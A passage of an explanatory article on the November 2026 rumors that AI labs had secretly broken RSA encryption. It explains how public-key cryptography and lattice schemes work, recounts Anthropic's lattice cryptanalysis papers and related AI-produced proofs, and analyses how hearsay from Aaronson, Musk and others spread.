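# The November 2026 rumors that AI had secretly broken encryption

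## The encryption in question and the order of events

In the second half of November 2026, a rumor spread that an AI company had secretly broken the encryption that protects the internet. Most versions named RSA-2048, a widely used system whose design dates from 1977. On Monday 30 November, Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, published four papers on a newer family of methods, lattice cryptography. Their main result is an algorithm for quantum computers that beats earlier ones in theory but is useless against the keys people use today. On 5 December, Anthropic and its competitor OpenAI announced in a joint statement that each had also found weaknesses in cryptography now in use. They did not name any algorithm or disclose their methods. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI described these weaknesses as unrelated to the lattice papers. So there were at least two separate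 sets of findings, and much of what people repeated in November is hard to match to either.

### How a secure connection works

Almost all digital connections now use some kind of encryption, as the University of Michigan cryptographer Chris Peikert explains in Stokel-Walker's *Is AI About to Break Encryption?* (2026). When a customer opens a bank's website, the browser and the bank's server at first share no secret, and anyone on the network between them can read what they send. They begin with a key exchange. Each side picks a private number, computes a public value from it and sends that value to the other. Each then combines the value it received with its own private number, and both get the same result. An eavesdropper who has copied both public values cannot work out that result.

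The browser now shares a key with another computer, but that computer may not be the bank's. To prove that it belongs to the bank, the server signs the exchange with a private signing key, and the browser checks the signature against a public key that a certificate ties to the bank's name. Both sides then encrypt everything they send with the shared key, using a fast cipher, very often AES (the Advanced Encryption Standard).

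AES works only between parties who already share a key. On the internet, strangers use public-key cryptography to agree on that key and to prove their identities. Public-key cryptography depends on calculations that are easy to do and very hard to undo. In RSA, the owner of a key multiplies two large secret primes, p and q, and publishes the product N. In RSA-2048, N is 2,048 bits long, or about 617 decimal digits. The owner also publishes a number e and keeps a matching number d secret. Anyone who knows p and q can easily compute d. To sign a message m (in practice, a short digest of it), the owner computes s = m^d mod N, the remainder when m^d is divided by N. Anyone can check the signature by confirming that s^e mod N equals m. The public literature contains no general way to forge such a signature that is easier than factoring N.

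Elliptic-curve cryptography, the other family in wide use, replaces multiplication of primes with a rule for adding points on a curve. A starting point G is public. The browser picks a secret number a and sends aG, which is G added to itself a times. The server picks its own secret number b and sends bG. Both can then compute abG. An eavesdropper would have to recover a from aG, a task called the discrete logarithm problem. Elliptic-curve keys are much shorter than RSA keys of similar strength, so modern browsers mostly use curves for key exchange, though they accept either family for signatures. Bitcoin also uses elliptic curves, to prove that the owner of a coin authorized its transfer.

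On a modern connection, somebody who could factor 2,048-bit numbers at will could pose as any website that signs with a 2,048-bit RSA key. That ability alone would not let them read recorded conversations whose keys came from an elliptic-curve exchange. They could, however, read recorded conversations from older systems that use RSA keys of that size to transport the conversation's key.

### What a quantum computer would change

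In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could solve factoring and the discrete logarithm problem efficiently. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can hold combinations of 0 and 1. Its algorithms have to make wrong answers cancel out, not just try every answer at once, and they can do this only when the problem has a suitable pattern. Factoring and discrete logarithms both contain a hidden repetition that Shor's method finds. AES has no known pattern of that kind. The best general quantum search roughly halves the effective length of an AES key, and using a longer key makes up for this.

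Opinions differ on how soon anyone will build a quantum computer large enough to break this encryption. Recht (2026), in *Cryptopocalypse*, points out that the internet still uses RSA 32 years after Shor's result, and that quantum engineers have never factored a number larger than 15. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, takes the danger much more seriously. It cites an estimate that 10,000 qubits might be enough to break P-256, a common elliptic curve, and reports that Google has moved its deadline for replacing the old methods to 2029. Both can be right, because Recht is describing what machines have done and Cloudflare is describing what designs on paper would need. Existing machines fall far short of those designs, but a company that must protect secrets for decades cannot wait to see how quickly that changes.

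An eavesdropper can store encrypted traffic now and decrypt it once that becomes possible, a practice known as "harvest now, decrypt later". Some of what people send today would still do damage if it came out in ten years, so officials take quantum computers seriously before any useful one exists, according to *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026), published by the security news site The Record.

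Signatures are different because the browser checks the bank's signature when it connects, so a forger who learns to imitate it in 2040 cannot go back and join a conversation that ended in 2026. Documents that must stay valid for decades are a partial exception, since a forger might backdate one. Engineers therefore replaced key exchange first and left signatures for later. That order makes sense while a quantum computer is far away. If one were close, forged identities would become the more pressing problem, and Cloudflare notes that Google has already begun to prioritize signatures.

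### Lattices and the new standards

Post-quantum cryptography consists of public-key methods that should withstand quantum computers as well as ordinary ones. The methods need no quantum equipment and, as Cloudflare notes, run as software on standard processors. NIST, the US standards agency, has issued standards for several of them. The two that matter most here are ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures. "ML" stands for "module lattice".

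A lattice is a regular grid of points. On a sheet of graph paper anyone can find the grid point nearest to a pencil mark. In many hundreds of dimensions, with an unhelpful description of the grid, the best public methods take far too long, while somebody who holds the right secret can do it quickly. Cryptographers turn this into a lock with a problem called learning with errors. Let A be a large table of random numbers and s a secret list of numbers. The owner publishes A together with

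b = As + e,

where e is a list of small random errors and all the arithmetic wraps around at a fixed number, as hours wrap around at twelve. Without e, ordinary school algebra would recover s from A and b. With e, the usual steps of elimination multiply the errors until they swamp the answer. In terms of the grid, As is a lattice point, b lies slightly off it, and the attacker has to find the way back.

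In an unstructured lattice, every entry of A is independent of the others. In a structured lattice, A consists of square blocks, and one column of each block determines the rest by a simple rule. The degree, n, is the side length of a block, and the rank, k, is the number of blocks along each side of A. ML-KEM-768, the middle of three sizes, has n = 256 and k = 3, so A has 768 rows and 768 columns. Its structure lets 9 × 256 = 2,304 numbers specify all 589,824 entries. This structure also makes keys smaller and calculations faster.

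The structure also gives an attacker something extra to work with. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, a guide for the security firm Trail of Bits, explains that the most practical attacks ignore the structure and treat the lattice as if it were a generic one. The standards thus rest on the assumption that nobody will find a way to exploit the structure. Some researchers disliked this assumption from the start. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin who specializes in quantum computing, recalls in *Now It Can Be Told* (2026) asking colleagues "why dance on the ledge?" when they could accept larger keys and a less structured problem. He reports that he never got an answer that fully made sense to him. The case for structure was mainly practical, and structure helped make ML-KEM efficient enough for almost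 everyone to adopt.

Adoption has been fast. Ryan lists Chrome, Safari, the messaging services Signal and iMessage, and OpenSSH, which administrators use to control remote machines. ML-DSA has spread more slowly, though some organizations have started signing software and certificates with it.

Hardly anyone relies on ML-KEM alone. Browsers generally use a hybrid key exchange, which runs an elliptic-curve exchange and ML-KEM together and combines the two secrets into one key. If one method turns out to be weak, the other still protects the connection, as heise's *Cloudflare aims for full quantum security by 2029* explained in the spring of 2026. At that time, over 65% of the human traffic reaching Cloudflare had post-quantum protection. By 1 December, Martin put the share of browser traffic using ML-KEM at about 70%.

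That number comes from Cloudflare's *Post-Quantum Encryption Worldwide*, a running chart of adoption that covers only requests reaching the company's own large network. A request counts as post-quantum only if both the browser and the server support the new method. The chart also covers only key exchange. On most of the same connections, the server still proves its identity with RSA or an elliptic curve, so a connection counted as post-quantum can still depend on the older mathematics for its signature.

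### Four meanings of "broken"

People used one word in November for events that differ enormously in their consequences.

In the loosest sense, a system is broken when somebody describes an attack faster than the best one known, even if it would take too long to ever carry out. Martin says cryptographers have an "infamously low bar" for calling a system broken. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic reported two results by its model Claude Mythos Preview, one of them an improved attack on a deliberately reduced version of AES. The weakness was real, but according to Anthropic's *discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, no software in production had to change because the full cipher remained secure.

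Some methods are faster only asymptotically, that is, once keys are large enough. They may not help at today's key sizes, as an invented example shows. Suppose that an old attack takes 2^(n/2) steps and a new one takes 2^(10(log₂ n)²). The new cost is quasi-polynomial, which means it grows faster than any fixed power of n but far more slowly than the old, exponential cost. At n = 16,384, the old attack needs 2^8192 steps and the new one only 2^1960. At n = 256, the old attack needs 2^128 steps and the new one 2^640, so the new attack is much slower. ML-KEM and ML-DSA both have n = 256. They gain strength by adding blocks without changing n, as a panel of 21 cryptographers observed in the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). Anthropic's speed-up, however, applies as n grows.

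Other attacks would be practical if the attacker had a large quantum computer. RSA and elliptic curves have been "broken" in this sense since 1994, and people still use them for banking. Anthropic's lattice algorithm also needs a quantum computer and is faster only asymptotically, so it is a long way from use.

Most people understand "broken" to mean that an attack works in practice on ordinary computers. For example, researchers broke SIKE, a candidate for post-quantum standardization, in about an hour on a laptop, according to QNu Labs, which sells quantum-security products. Anthropic's other July result, an attack on a proposed signature scheme called HAWK that nobody had yet deployed, came close to this. Matthew Green's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) points out that the HAWK attack runs in a few hours against a weakened version of the scheme, so anyone can run the code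 and see whether it recovers the key, whereas a subtle speed-up on paper takes much more effort to check. A company able to factor 2,048-bit numbers would be in an even better position than the HAWK researchers, because it could prove its ability without revealing its method. It would only have to publish the two factors of a number that someone else had chosen, and anybody could multiply them to check.

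A program can be faulty even when the mathematics behind it is sound. The Heartbleed bug of 2014, a missing check in the OpenSSL software, let attackers read pieces of a server's memory, sometimes including its private keys. Programmers added the check, administrators replaced their keys, and RSA was no weaker than before. A flaw in the mathematics can't be repaired this way, so everyone who uses the method has to move to another, which takes years.

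The joint statement of 5 December rules out a mere programming error, since the two companies located the weaknesses "in the underlying mathematics". It leaves open whether an attack would need a quantum computer or how much it would cost. Aaronson and Ryan seemed to disagree about the lattice papers, but they were writing about different things. Aaronson wrote that some of the main post-quantum methods were not really post-quantum at all, referring to a class of mathematical problems. Ryan was referring to the keys in use when he wrote that the results "do not break lattice-based cryptography". Aaronson added in the same post that the lattice result posed no imminent danger to current encryption. He had only rumors to go on about whether the labs held any other result that did.

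### The order of events

Two of the dates below mark events in pure mathematics, which are included because they changed what people were prepared to believe. Aaronson could not trace the source of the wilder rumors about encryption, but he said the pace of recent mathematical discovery kept him from dismissing them.

- **16 November:** Anthropic shares its lattice results with several outside cryptographers.
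- **20 November:** Levent Alpöge announces a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude; Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, records the computer checks that confirm it.
- **23 November:** Anthropic and OpenAI each release a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem, as Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, relates.
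- **25 November:** Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, writes that he is "virtually certain" the AI labs hold cryptographic "bombshells", and much less sure of their nature.
- **27–28 November:** The press takes up the story, with headlines such as Wisevoter's *Scott Aaronson Says AI Labs Hold Crypto Breakthroughs* (2026).
- **29 November:** The Cryptography Incident Review Group makes its existence public.
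- **30 November:** Anthropic publishes the four lattice papers, and the review group its initial assessment.
- **2 December:** US agencies warn of advances in attacking cryptography and call for a faster move to post-quantum methods; eight technology companies back the call.
- **5 December:** Anthropic and OpenAI announce that they separately found other weaknesses, in cryptography now in use.

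## Hearsay: what people said they had been told

The rumor had been going around for about ten days when Scott Aaronson first wrote about it at any length. EconoTimes' *Aaronson Rejects Rumors of Practical RSA-Breaking Factoring Method* (2026) dates the online claims to mid-November. BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) reported on 26 November that Andrew Curran, who follows the leading AI companies closely, had written on X that talk of cryptographic breakthroughs at OpenAI and Anthropic was about ten days old. Both accounts put the start close to 16 November, the day Anthropic shared its lattice results with several outside cryptographers. A garbled leak from that group would explain the timing well, but nobody has shown that there was one. America 2.0's *Has RSA encryption been broken?* (2026) is a web page that tracked the claim from 28 November. It found speculation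 as early as October and then posts in November that were anonymous, which leaves no first speaker to question.

### Aaronson's posts of 24, 25 and 27 November

People took Aaronson's words seriously partly because he had worked for OpenAI. His post of 24 November was about pure mathematics: it explained the two new proofs that VP ≠ VNP and didn't mention cryptography. Readers asked him about encryption anyway, and he later wrote that he had refused to lie when commenters asked him directly.

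On 25 November, the day before Thanksgiving, Aaronson addressed the rumors in a short passage of a long post about other mathematical results. He predicted that AI would go on finding surprising new algorithms and that "some of those algorithms will break currently deployed cryptosystems". In a widely quoted sentence, he wrote that he was "virtually certain, from multiple reliable sources", that the labs were "sitting on one or more bombshells in that area". But "until I either see details or hear directly from someone at a lab", he wrote, he felt "much, much less confident" about what the bombshells were. He worried that a "game of Telephone" had mangled the exact statements. He told readers concerned mainly about their Bitcoin wallets to look elsewhere for rumors about ECDSA, the elliptic-curve signature method that Bitcoin uses.

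The condition about hearing directly from someone at a lab implies that nobody at a lab had yet described the results to him. His "multiple reliable sources" were therefore probably people outside the companies, or people repeating what others had told them.

His wording also encouraged the misunderstanding that he then had to correct. He was reporting what he had heard only in the sentence about bombshells. The sentence about algorithms that will break deployed cryptosystems was a forecast, but "that area" comes right after it, so a reader could fairly conclude that the labs already had such algorithms.

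Two days later Aaronson (2026), in *Every call*, separated the specific information he had from the rumors he had heard. The post is a comic dialogue in which Rich Midwit, who writes for a financial newsletter, interrupts Thanksgiving dinner to ask whether the labs have broken RSA. Aaronson replies that he has "specific information" about a coming "major breakthrough in theoretical cryptanalysis", which "will not lead to imminent danger" for any system in use. He has also heard "endless rumors" about what else the labs might hold, including breaks that would be dangerous if real, but he has no "specific, actionable information" about those. He still takes them seriously because many earlier rumors about mathematical breakthroughs at the labs had turned out to be correct, and because it would be astonishing luck if every current protocol survived the new AI mathematicians intact.

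The lattice papers appeared three days after that post and fit his description of the coming breakthrough, so whoever told him about it was well informed. This lends much less support to the reports of dangerous breaks he was also hearing, since he does not suggest that they came from the same people. In his post of 30 November, Aaronson compared himself to a man who has heard meowing from a bag and is almost certain that it holds a cat. The man has also been told that the bag holds venomous snakes and live Ebola, and he does not know how much to believe that. By then hundreds of people on social media had attacked Aaronson as a rumor-monger, a charge he rejected.

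### How the claim became "RSA-2048 is broken"

In mid-November, a rumor spread that an AI lab had found a way to factor large numbers in polynomial time on an ordinary computer. This was more precise than anything in Aaronson's posts. Theorists would write it as "factoring is in P", where P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps no greater than some fixed power of the input's length.

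The best public method for numbers of this size, the number field sieve, takes longer than that. To factor a number N, it needs roughly

exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

steps, which grows more slowly than an exponential in the number of digits but faster than any fixed power. A polynomial-time method would be one of the great discoveries in the subject. Like any asymptotic speed-up, it might still be useless at today's key sizes. If it took n^12 steps for an n-bit number (the exponent is invented), a 2,048-bit key would need 2^132 steps, while the formula gives the number field sieve about 2^117, so the old method would still be tens of thousands of times faster. "Factoring is in P" and "RSA-2048 is broken" are therefore separate claims, and someone who had good evidence for the first would still need more to support the second.

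BigGo Finance attributed the factoring claim to Aaronson, reporting that, according to his blog, OpenAI or Anthropic or both might have found such a method. The text of his post of 25 November mentions neither factoring nor RSA, though he may have discussed the claim with readers in the comments. About three hours after the post, The Defiant's *Aaronson Qualifies Unverified AI Factoring Rumors* (2026) described him as qualifying rumors that already existed, which fits the dates better than treating him as their source. EconoTimes made the opposite mistake on 27 November, reporting in a headline that he had rejected the factoring rumor. He wrote that same day that he was "forced to take such rumors seriously".

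The factoring rumor was older than Aaronson's post. *MIT Technology Review Reports Rumors of AI Cryptography Breakthrough Spark Frenzy* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of the magazine's article, instead describes speculation that began with Aaronson's "bombshells" and soon coalesced into a rumor about factoring. Because Aaronson was respected and his statement was vague, readers who already knew the precise rumor could take his statement as confirmation, although he had said he was unsure of the details that made the rumor precise.

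The claim was still about factoring over the following weekend. On Sunday 29 November, Lemmer-Webber (2026), a free software developer, wrote on the social network Mastodon that she was hearing "through various channels" that "a breakthrough in factoring primes may be out soon". She presented this as a rumor and gave it as a reason for people to check which keys they relied on. In her version, the breakthrough was still to come and its effect on RSA was uncertain.

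The version that reached the largest audience dropped those limits. The AI engineer Franz Bruckhoff claimed on X that an unnamed frontier lab had already cracked 2,048-bit RSA, a key size in common use. Elon Musk replied, "I've heard this from a few people", The News International's *Elon Musk weighs in on rumors of AI lab breaking RSA-2048 encryption* (2026) reported. Kommersant's *Маск прокомментировал данные о взломе алгоритма шифрования RSA-2048 с помощью ИИ* (2026) noted that he named no laboratory and gave no technical details. Compared with the earlier "one or more bombshells", this version added the name of the system, the size of the key and the claim of practical success, none of which was supported by public evidence.

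Musk's reply is also ambiguous. "This" might mean that people with knowledge of a lab had told him about a break, or only that several people had mentioned the rumor to him. Almost anyone in the industry would have heard the rumor from several people by that weekend, so his reply could be honest and still give no reason to believe Bruckhoff.

Other accounts turned the story into one about P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. The News International said that the hidden breakthroughs pointed to an answer, and America 2.0 found people claiming that a lab had proved P = NP, which would mean that many problems encryption depends on have fast solutions. The theorem the labs had published, VP ≠ VNP, suggests instead that P ≠ NP. Aaronson's fictional caller also garbles the theorem, asking whether the proof of "VP=VPN" breaks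 cryptography.

### Why people believed it

In the autumn of 2026, people could no longer safely dismiss a claim about AI and mathematics just because it sounded absurd. On 20 November, Alpöge announced a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which came with 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that somebody asked him at dinner the night before whether such a proof was still several years away.

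The Riemann hypothesis is about how the primes are spread among the whole numbers. In Aaronson's summary, the hypothesis is that the count of primes up to n is very close to what it would be if each number x were prime with probability 1/ln x, independently of the rest, and that the error is never much larger than the square root of n. An RSA key is the product of two primes, but a more exact count of the primes would give an attacker almost no help in finding those two. RSA-2048 uses primes of 1,024 bits, and there are more than 2^1013 of them.

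More generally, the proof could not have made RSA suddenly weaker. Mathematicians had long been proving results of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, this algorithm is fast". Anyone could run such an algorithm without waiting for the proof, and it would have been just as fast on 19 November as on 21 November. The proof only changed how sure people could be of its speed. AI had also already proved a weaker version, which places the relevant zeros of Riemann's zeta function within 3/8 of the line where the full hypothesis puts them. Aaronson wrote that this carried most of the implications for number theory. EconoTimes also reported a note from K33, a digital-asset research firm, saying that the new proof did not show Bitcoin's cryptography to be broken.

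The proofs of VP ≠ VNP, released on 23 November, have even less to do with breaking encryption. They concern the permanent, a number computed from a square table of numbers. It is a sum of products like the better-known determinant, but without the minus signs. Determinants can be computed quickly, but Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that any method of computing the permanent by additions and multiplications needs a number of operations that grows faster than any fixed power of n, the number of rows in the table. Anthropic's lower bound is exp(Ω(log^(4/3) n)) and OpenAI's is exp(Ω(log^(5/4) n)), where Ω means "at least some constant times".

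These proofs show that a calculation takes a lot of computation, whereas breaking a cryptosystem means showing that a calculation takes less computation than people thought. In *Every call*, Aaronson notes the irony that a step towards P ≠ NP is a step towards someday proving cryptography secure. He explains that it would be only a step because P ≠ NP is necessary but not sufficient for secure cryptography based on hard problems. RSA could be broken even if P ≠ NP, because factoring may be easier than the hardest problems in NP.

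According to BigGo Finance, OpenAI said it had obtained its proof by 6 November, 17 days before releasing it. A company that had withheld one important theorem for over two weeks could plausibly be withholding another. Curran also inferred from the close resemblance between the two companies' recent results that if one had mastered a certain algorithm, the other very likely had too. This is reasonable, but it assumes that the algorithm exists.

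A less famous result gave the believers a better argument. In his post of 24 November, Aaronson mentioned that OpenAI and Anthropic had recently refuted the exponential time hypothesis, the assumption that a standard problem in logic takes exponential time to solve. AI had therefore shown that a problem widely thought to be hard was easier than expected, as a code-breaker would need to do for factoring. The result lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%, and the VP ≠ VNP proofs raised it to 96%. It has limited bearing on factoring, because the number field sieve already runs in far less than exponential time, so RSA never depended on the hypothesis. Still, the refutation showed that AI could find unexpected algorithms as well as prove theorems.

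The factoring records of September 2026 were the evidence closest to RSA itself. The public record for the RSA challenge numbers, which had stood at 829 bits since 2020, rose to 862 bits and then to 896. According to Newsroom America's summary, an Anthropic engineer used Claude to help factor a 270-digit number, the same length as the 896-bit one, by coordinating computing capacity rather than discovering a new algorithm. For this work, AI agents adapted existing software to run on more powerful hardware.

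By an estimate from the number field sieve formula, factoring an 896-bit number takes nearly seven times as much work as factoring an 829-bit one, and factoring a 2,048-bit number takes about 35 billion times as much work as factoring an 896-bit one. Better software and more machines can make up a factor of seven, and perhaps the factor of 30 between 896 and 1,024 bits, but not a factor of 35 billion. According to Newsroom America's summary, MIT Technology Review also reported that AI agents supervised by Google DeepMind researchers had found two weaknesses in 1,024-bit RSA systems. Anyone who still had 1,024-bit keys had good reason to worry, but the report was no evidence about 2,048-bit keys.

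If anything, the September record is weak evidence against a secret factoring method at Anthropic. An engineer with access to a fast method would have had little need to coordinate so much hardware to run the old one. But the company might have found the method later, or told very few employees about it.

Finally, there was Anthropic's July attack on HAWK, a lattice-based signature proposal. HAWK's weakness has no bearing on factoring, but the attack showed that a model could find a serious flaw in a design that specialists were considering as a standard. The cryptographer Matthew Green was fairly cheerful about it at the time. In a passage that the programmer Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, Green argued that AI was becoming good at breaking cryptography at an ideal moment, while the world was still choosing replacements for RSA and elliptic curves, and that the result could be better-tested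 standards. He made an exception for the possibility that AI would undermine all the hard problems on which public-key cryptography might rest, which is what many people feared in November.

According to BigGo Finance, Axios cited more than 20 people familiar with internal discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic in reporting that many employees worried about whether the companies could safely release their newest models. An OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements might slow releases. People on social media connected this to the encryption rumor and asked whether a code-breaking discovery was the real reason for the delay, but their only evidence was that both stories were in the news.

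### The doubters

Charles Guillemet, the technology chief of Ledger, was among the first to dispute the rumors, though he too had heard that several large AI organizations had broken mainstream encryption. The Defiant reported on 25 November that he doubted that it had been completely broken. Ledger makes devices that store cryptocurrency keys, so it has a commercial interest in keeping customers calm, but Guillemet's argument was about published papers and anyone could check it.

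That day Google Research posted six mathematics papers by AI agents, some of them about factoring and discrete logarithms, and social media accounts took them as proof that AI had cracked RSA. Guillemet replied that the papers "didn't break anything". He read the factoring paper as the first proof of the number field sieve's running time that did not depend on unproven assumptions. Engineers had already assumed this running time when choosing RSA key lengths, so proving it did not change how long keys should be. The discrete logarithm paper covered only finite fields of small characteristic, number systems that cryptographers had long ruled out for practical use. Researchers had shown in 2014 that discrete logarithms in such fields can be computed in quasi-polynomial time.

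Guillemet added that the Google papers were very likely the origin of the rumor. This is less convincing, because the rumor was already about ten days old when the papers came out. He could still be partly right if an author or early reader mentioned in mid-November that AI had a new result about factoring, since listeners might well have thought this meant a new way to factor. In that case the rumor would have mixed at least two real pieces of work, Google's theorem about the sieve and Anthropic's algorithm for lattices, neither of which threatened an RSA key.

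Other skeptics pointed to the lack of evidence. As of 25 November, The Defiant had found no public confirmation that either lab had a polynomial-time factoring algorithm. EconoTimes called the claim unsubstantiated two days later. On 29 November, the tracker America 2.0 rated the evidence that anyone had broken RSA as "low", the lowest of its four grades. A published method or a statement from a lab would have raised the rating to "mixed". A "credible" rating required a method that outside cryptographers had checked or a repeatable demonstration on a non-trivial key. Ben Recht later called the episode "irresponsible rumor mongering".

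The Defiant and America 2.0 were right that the public had been shown nothing. The lack of a demonstration was a good reason not to believe that RSA-2048 was broken, but a much weaker reason to believe that the labs had found nothing, because a lab with a dangerous result would also have published nothing. No document available to either publication in November described the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December.

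### How many witnesses there were

By the end of November, at least five people had said publicly that they had heard something about AI and broken encryption: Aaronson, Curran, Guillemet, Lemmer-Webber and Musk. In their reported remarks, none of them claimed to have seen a method or named the person who told them. Guillemet doubted what he had heard. Bruckhoff made the strongest claim, and coverage of his post gives no source for it. America 2.0 said the rumor had no named source.

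Reports from five people are stronger evidence than a report from one only if the five learned of the claim separately. Suppose, using invented figures, that you give the claim a 1% chance of being true before hearing any testimony, and that a person is five times as likely to report it if it is true as if it is false. One report raises the chance to about 5%. Three independent reports multiply the odds by 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 and raise the chance to about 56%. But if all three people heard it from the same informant, they are in effect one witness, and the chance stays at about 5%.

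Aaronson's "multiple reliable sources" may have been independent of one another, but only he could judge that. If several cryptographers had attended the same briefing and each described it to him honestly, their accounts would still have a single origin. Those accounts would be fairly strong evidence that the briefing took place and was about cryptography, but poor evidence about any result that nobody presented there. The public could not establish even one independent source for the RSA claim. Most of the people who repeated it after 25 November could have read Aaronson, or someone who had.

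The details also suggest that the witnesses did not have separate knowledge. Witnesses who do usually contribute different pieces, such as a date, a type of machine or the name of a team, and an outsider can check whether the pieces fit. Here, later accounts contained hardly any new information. The main addition was the figure 2,048, which is a common size for an RSA key and so an obvious one to guess. News coverage then made the witnesses seem more numerous than they were. The News International, for example, reported that "leading experts" believed AI companies were sitting on "bombshell" revelations, when only one expert had used the word "bombshells".

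Some people based their suspicions on silence rather than testimony. The mathematician Marcus du Sautoy, quoted in The News International, wondered why nobody was talking about the problem underlying electronic secrecy, and suggested that perhaps the companies had already solved it and kept quiet. According to BigGo Finance, Aaronson had noticed that the 376 research results OpenAI released in October covered many areas of mathematics and theoretical computer science but not cryptography. He had also heard that AI companies were quietly testing whether their internal models could break important protocols.

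The gap in published work on cryptography was weak evidence that companies were withholding a discovery. So many results were appearing in neighboring fields that the gap needed some explanation, and this was a natural one. But a company may have decided to publish nothing on cryptography until it had a disclosure policy, whatever its models found. Or its models might have tried and failed, and companies seldom announce failures. OpenAI's statement of 5 December that it had withheld findings supports the first explanation. Even so, nobody could have learned from the gap alone which cryptosystem was affected or whether the weakness was practical.

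On 5 December, the blogger Zvi (2026) judged in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* that there had been more than rumors behind the story, but that much of the early talk looked like a misinterpretation of Aaronson. As far as outsiders could tell, the word "cracked" was wrong. The misinterpretation explains much of what happened after 25 November, but it cannot explain the factoring claim, which people were already repeating before Aaronson's post.

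The rumor was more reliable about the existence of a discovery than about which system it affected, which made it hard to decide what to do. Lemmer-Webber urged people to audit their infrastructure, which was sensible whatever the labs had found, and to move from RSA to elliptic curves. That move would help if the rumor was right about factoring, but it might not if someone repeating the rumor had said "RSA" in place of another system. Nobody who had only heard the rumor could tell which was the case.

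## Documents: a workshop schedule, an empty web page and a guessed title

While people were repeating the RSA rumor, three written traces of Anthropic's lattice work became known before the company published it: a workshop schedule, a web page with no statement on it and a scrambled version of a paper's title. A skeptic could at least try to find the original of each, which nobody could do with a remark that had passed through several people.

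### The workshop at MIT

Andrew Curran, whose post on X helped date the rumor to mid-November, also reported that MIT hosted a closed event called the Lattice Frontier Workshop around 17 November. He said the schedule listed a panel on "the Anthropic results" and that somebody later changed that line. Curran's post is the only source for this account. Confirming it would require a saved copy of the earlier schedule or an account from somebody who attended.

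The reported workshop's date fits the account that the Cryptography Incident Review Group gave on 30 November. The group wrote that Anthropic had shared the lattice results with "several of us" on 16 November, a day before the workshop was reported to have taken place. Three of the group's 21 members work at MIT. But the group didn't mention a workshop in its statement, and the specialists could have received the results by email.

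Even if the copy of the schedule is genuine, "the Anthropic results" could have meant the attack on HAWK, also a lattice scheme, that Anthropic had published in July. People at a lattice workshop in November had good reason to discuss it. The change to the line counts against this reading, since nobody needed to hide work that had been public for four months, but organizers also edit schedules for routine reasons.

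If the panel was about the unpublished papers, the schedule would show that a roomful of specialists knew of new results on lattices by 17 November. This would not support any claim about RSA, but it would help explain how such a claim arose. Someone who knows little about lattices and hears that experts have held a closed panel on an AI company's code-breaking results is likely to think of RSA, the one cryptosystem they know by name.

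### The review group's empty page

Early on Sunday 29 November, Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, posted a link on X to the website of the little-known Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that the link led to a page for a statement that "has not been published yet". The site's front page had only one entry under its statements heading, "Forthcoming statement".

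The Cryptography Incident Review Group says its purpose is to review advances in cryptanalysis, the study of how to attack cryptosystems. It advises on "how to disclose a break", communicating with the people affected and planning for resilience. Its members serve in a personal capacity, and the site lists their employers for identification only. The site does not give the group's founding date, so the members may have formed it because of Anthropic's results or had the idea earlier.

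This was alarming to anyone already worried about encryption, because an employee of one of the two companies named in the rumor had linked to a group that handles broken cryptosystems, and the group was about to make its first statement. The Information's *Why Anthropic’s Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* compared the weeks of mathematical breakthroughs to the plot of a "Knives Out" film, with vague social media posts from employees among the clues.

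Weis tried to calm things down the same day with another post, which Otto (2026) quotes in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*. He wrote that CIRG "is an independent review group for cryptography work, not an Anthropic group" and that nobody should take his earlier post as "any sort of announcement or intentional vague post". Anthropic did not answer Otto's request for comment.

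There is no reason to doubt that the group was independent, but the correction left out what readers most wanted to know. Several members had already had Anthropic's results for 13 days, and the forthcoming statement turned out to be their assessment of those results. Weis may not have been free to say so. Readers who concluded from his link that Anthropic had dealings with the group were right, and his correction, though accurate, would have led them to doubt it.

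At least seven of the 21 people on the membership list are best known for their work on lattices, including Daniele Micciancio, Chris Peikert and Vadim Lyubashevsky. Lyubashevsky helped design both ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Several other members specialize in zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing anything else. Only a few are known for attacks on RSA. Nadia Heninger, for example, has found large numbers of badly generated RSA keys in use on the internet, and Alexander May has shown how to recover some RSA keys when part of the secret leaks.

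A panel convened to judge a new factoring method would probably have included more people who work on factoring, so the list was weak evidence that the subject was lattices. It was weak because a standing group for all sorts of incidents would want broad expertise, and lattice specialists make up a large part of the field.

Hardly any of the coverage drew on the list in this way. Otto did note that the members included lattice researchers, and that CIRG had not said whether its work was related to the talk about AI, how it chose incidents or whether it had any formal authority. But the rumor Otto described alongside the group was still the one about factoring, which the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase had addressed in a blog post the day before. Tangermann called Weis's link "mysterious" and went straight on to Musk and RSA-2048. Tangermann also quoted the MIT cryptographer Vinod Vaikuntanathan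 on the "steady stream of speculation" about AI labs breaking cryptography, but did not mention that Vaikuntanathan was a member of the group.

### How a hash commits someone to a text

That night Charles Hoskinson, the founder of the cryptocurrency Cardano, posted on X a cryptographic hash of a paper's title. The hash looked like a line of gibberish. Aaronson explained that Hoskinson wanted to keep the title secret at the time but be able to prove later that he had known it.

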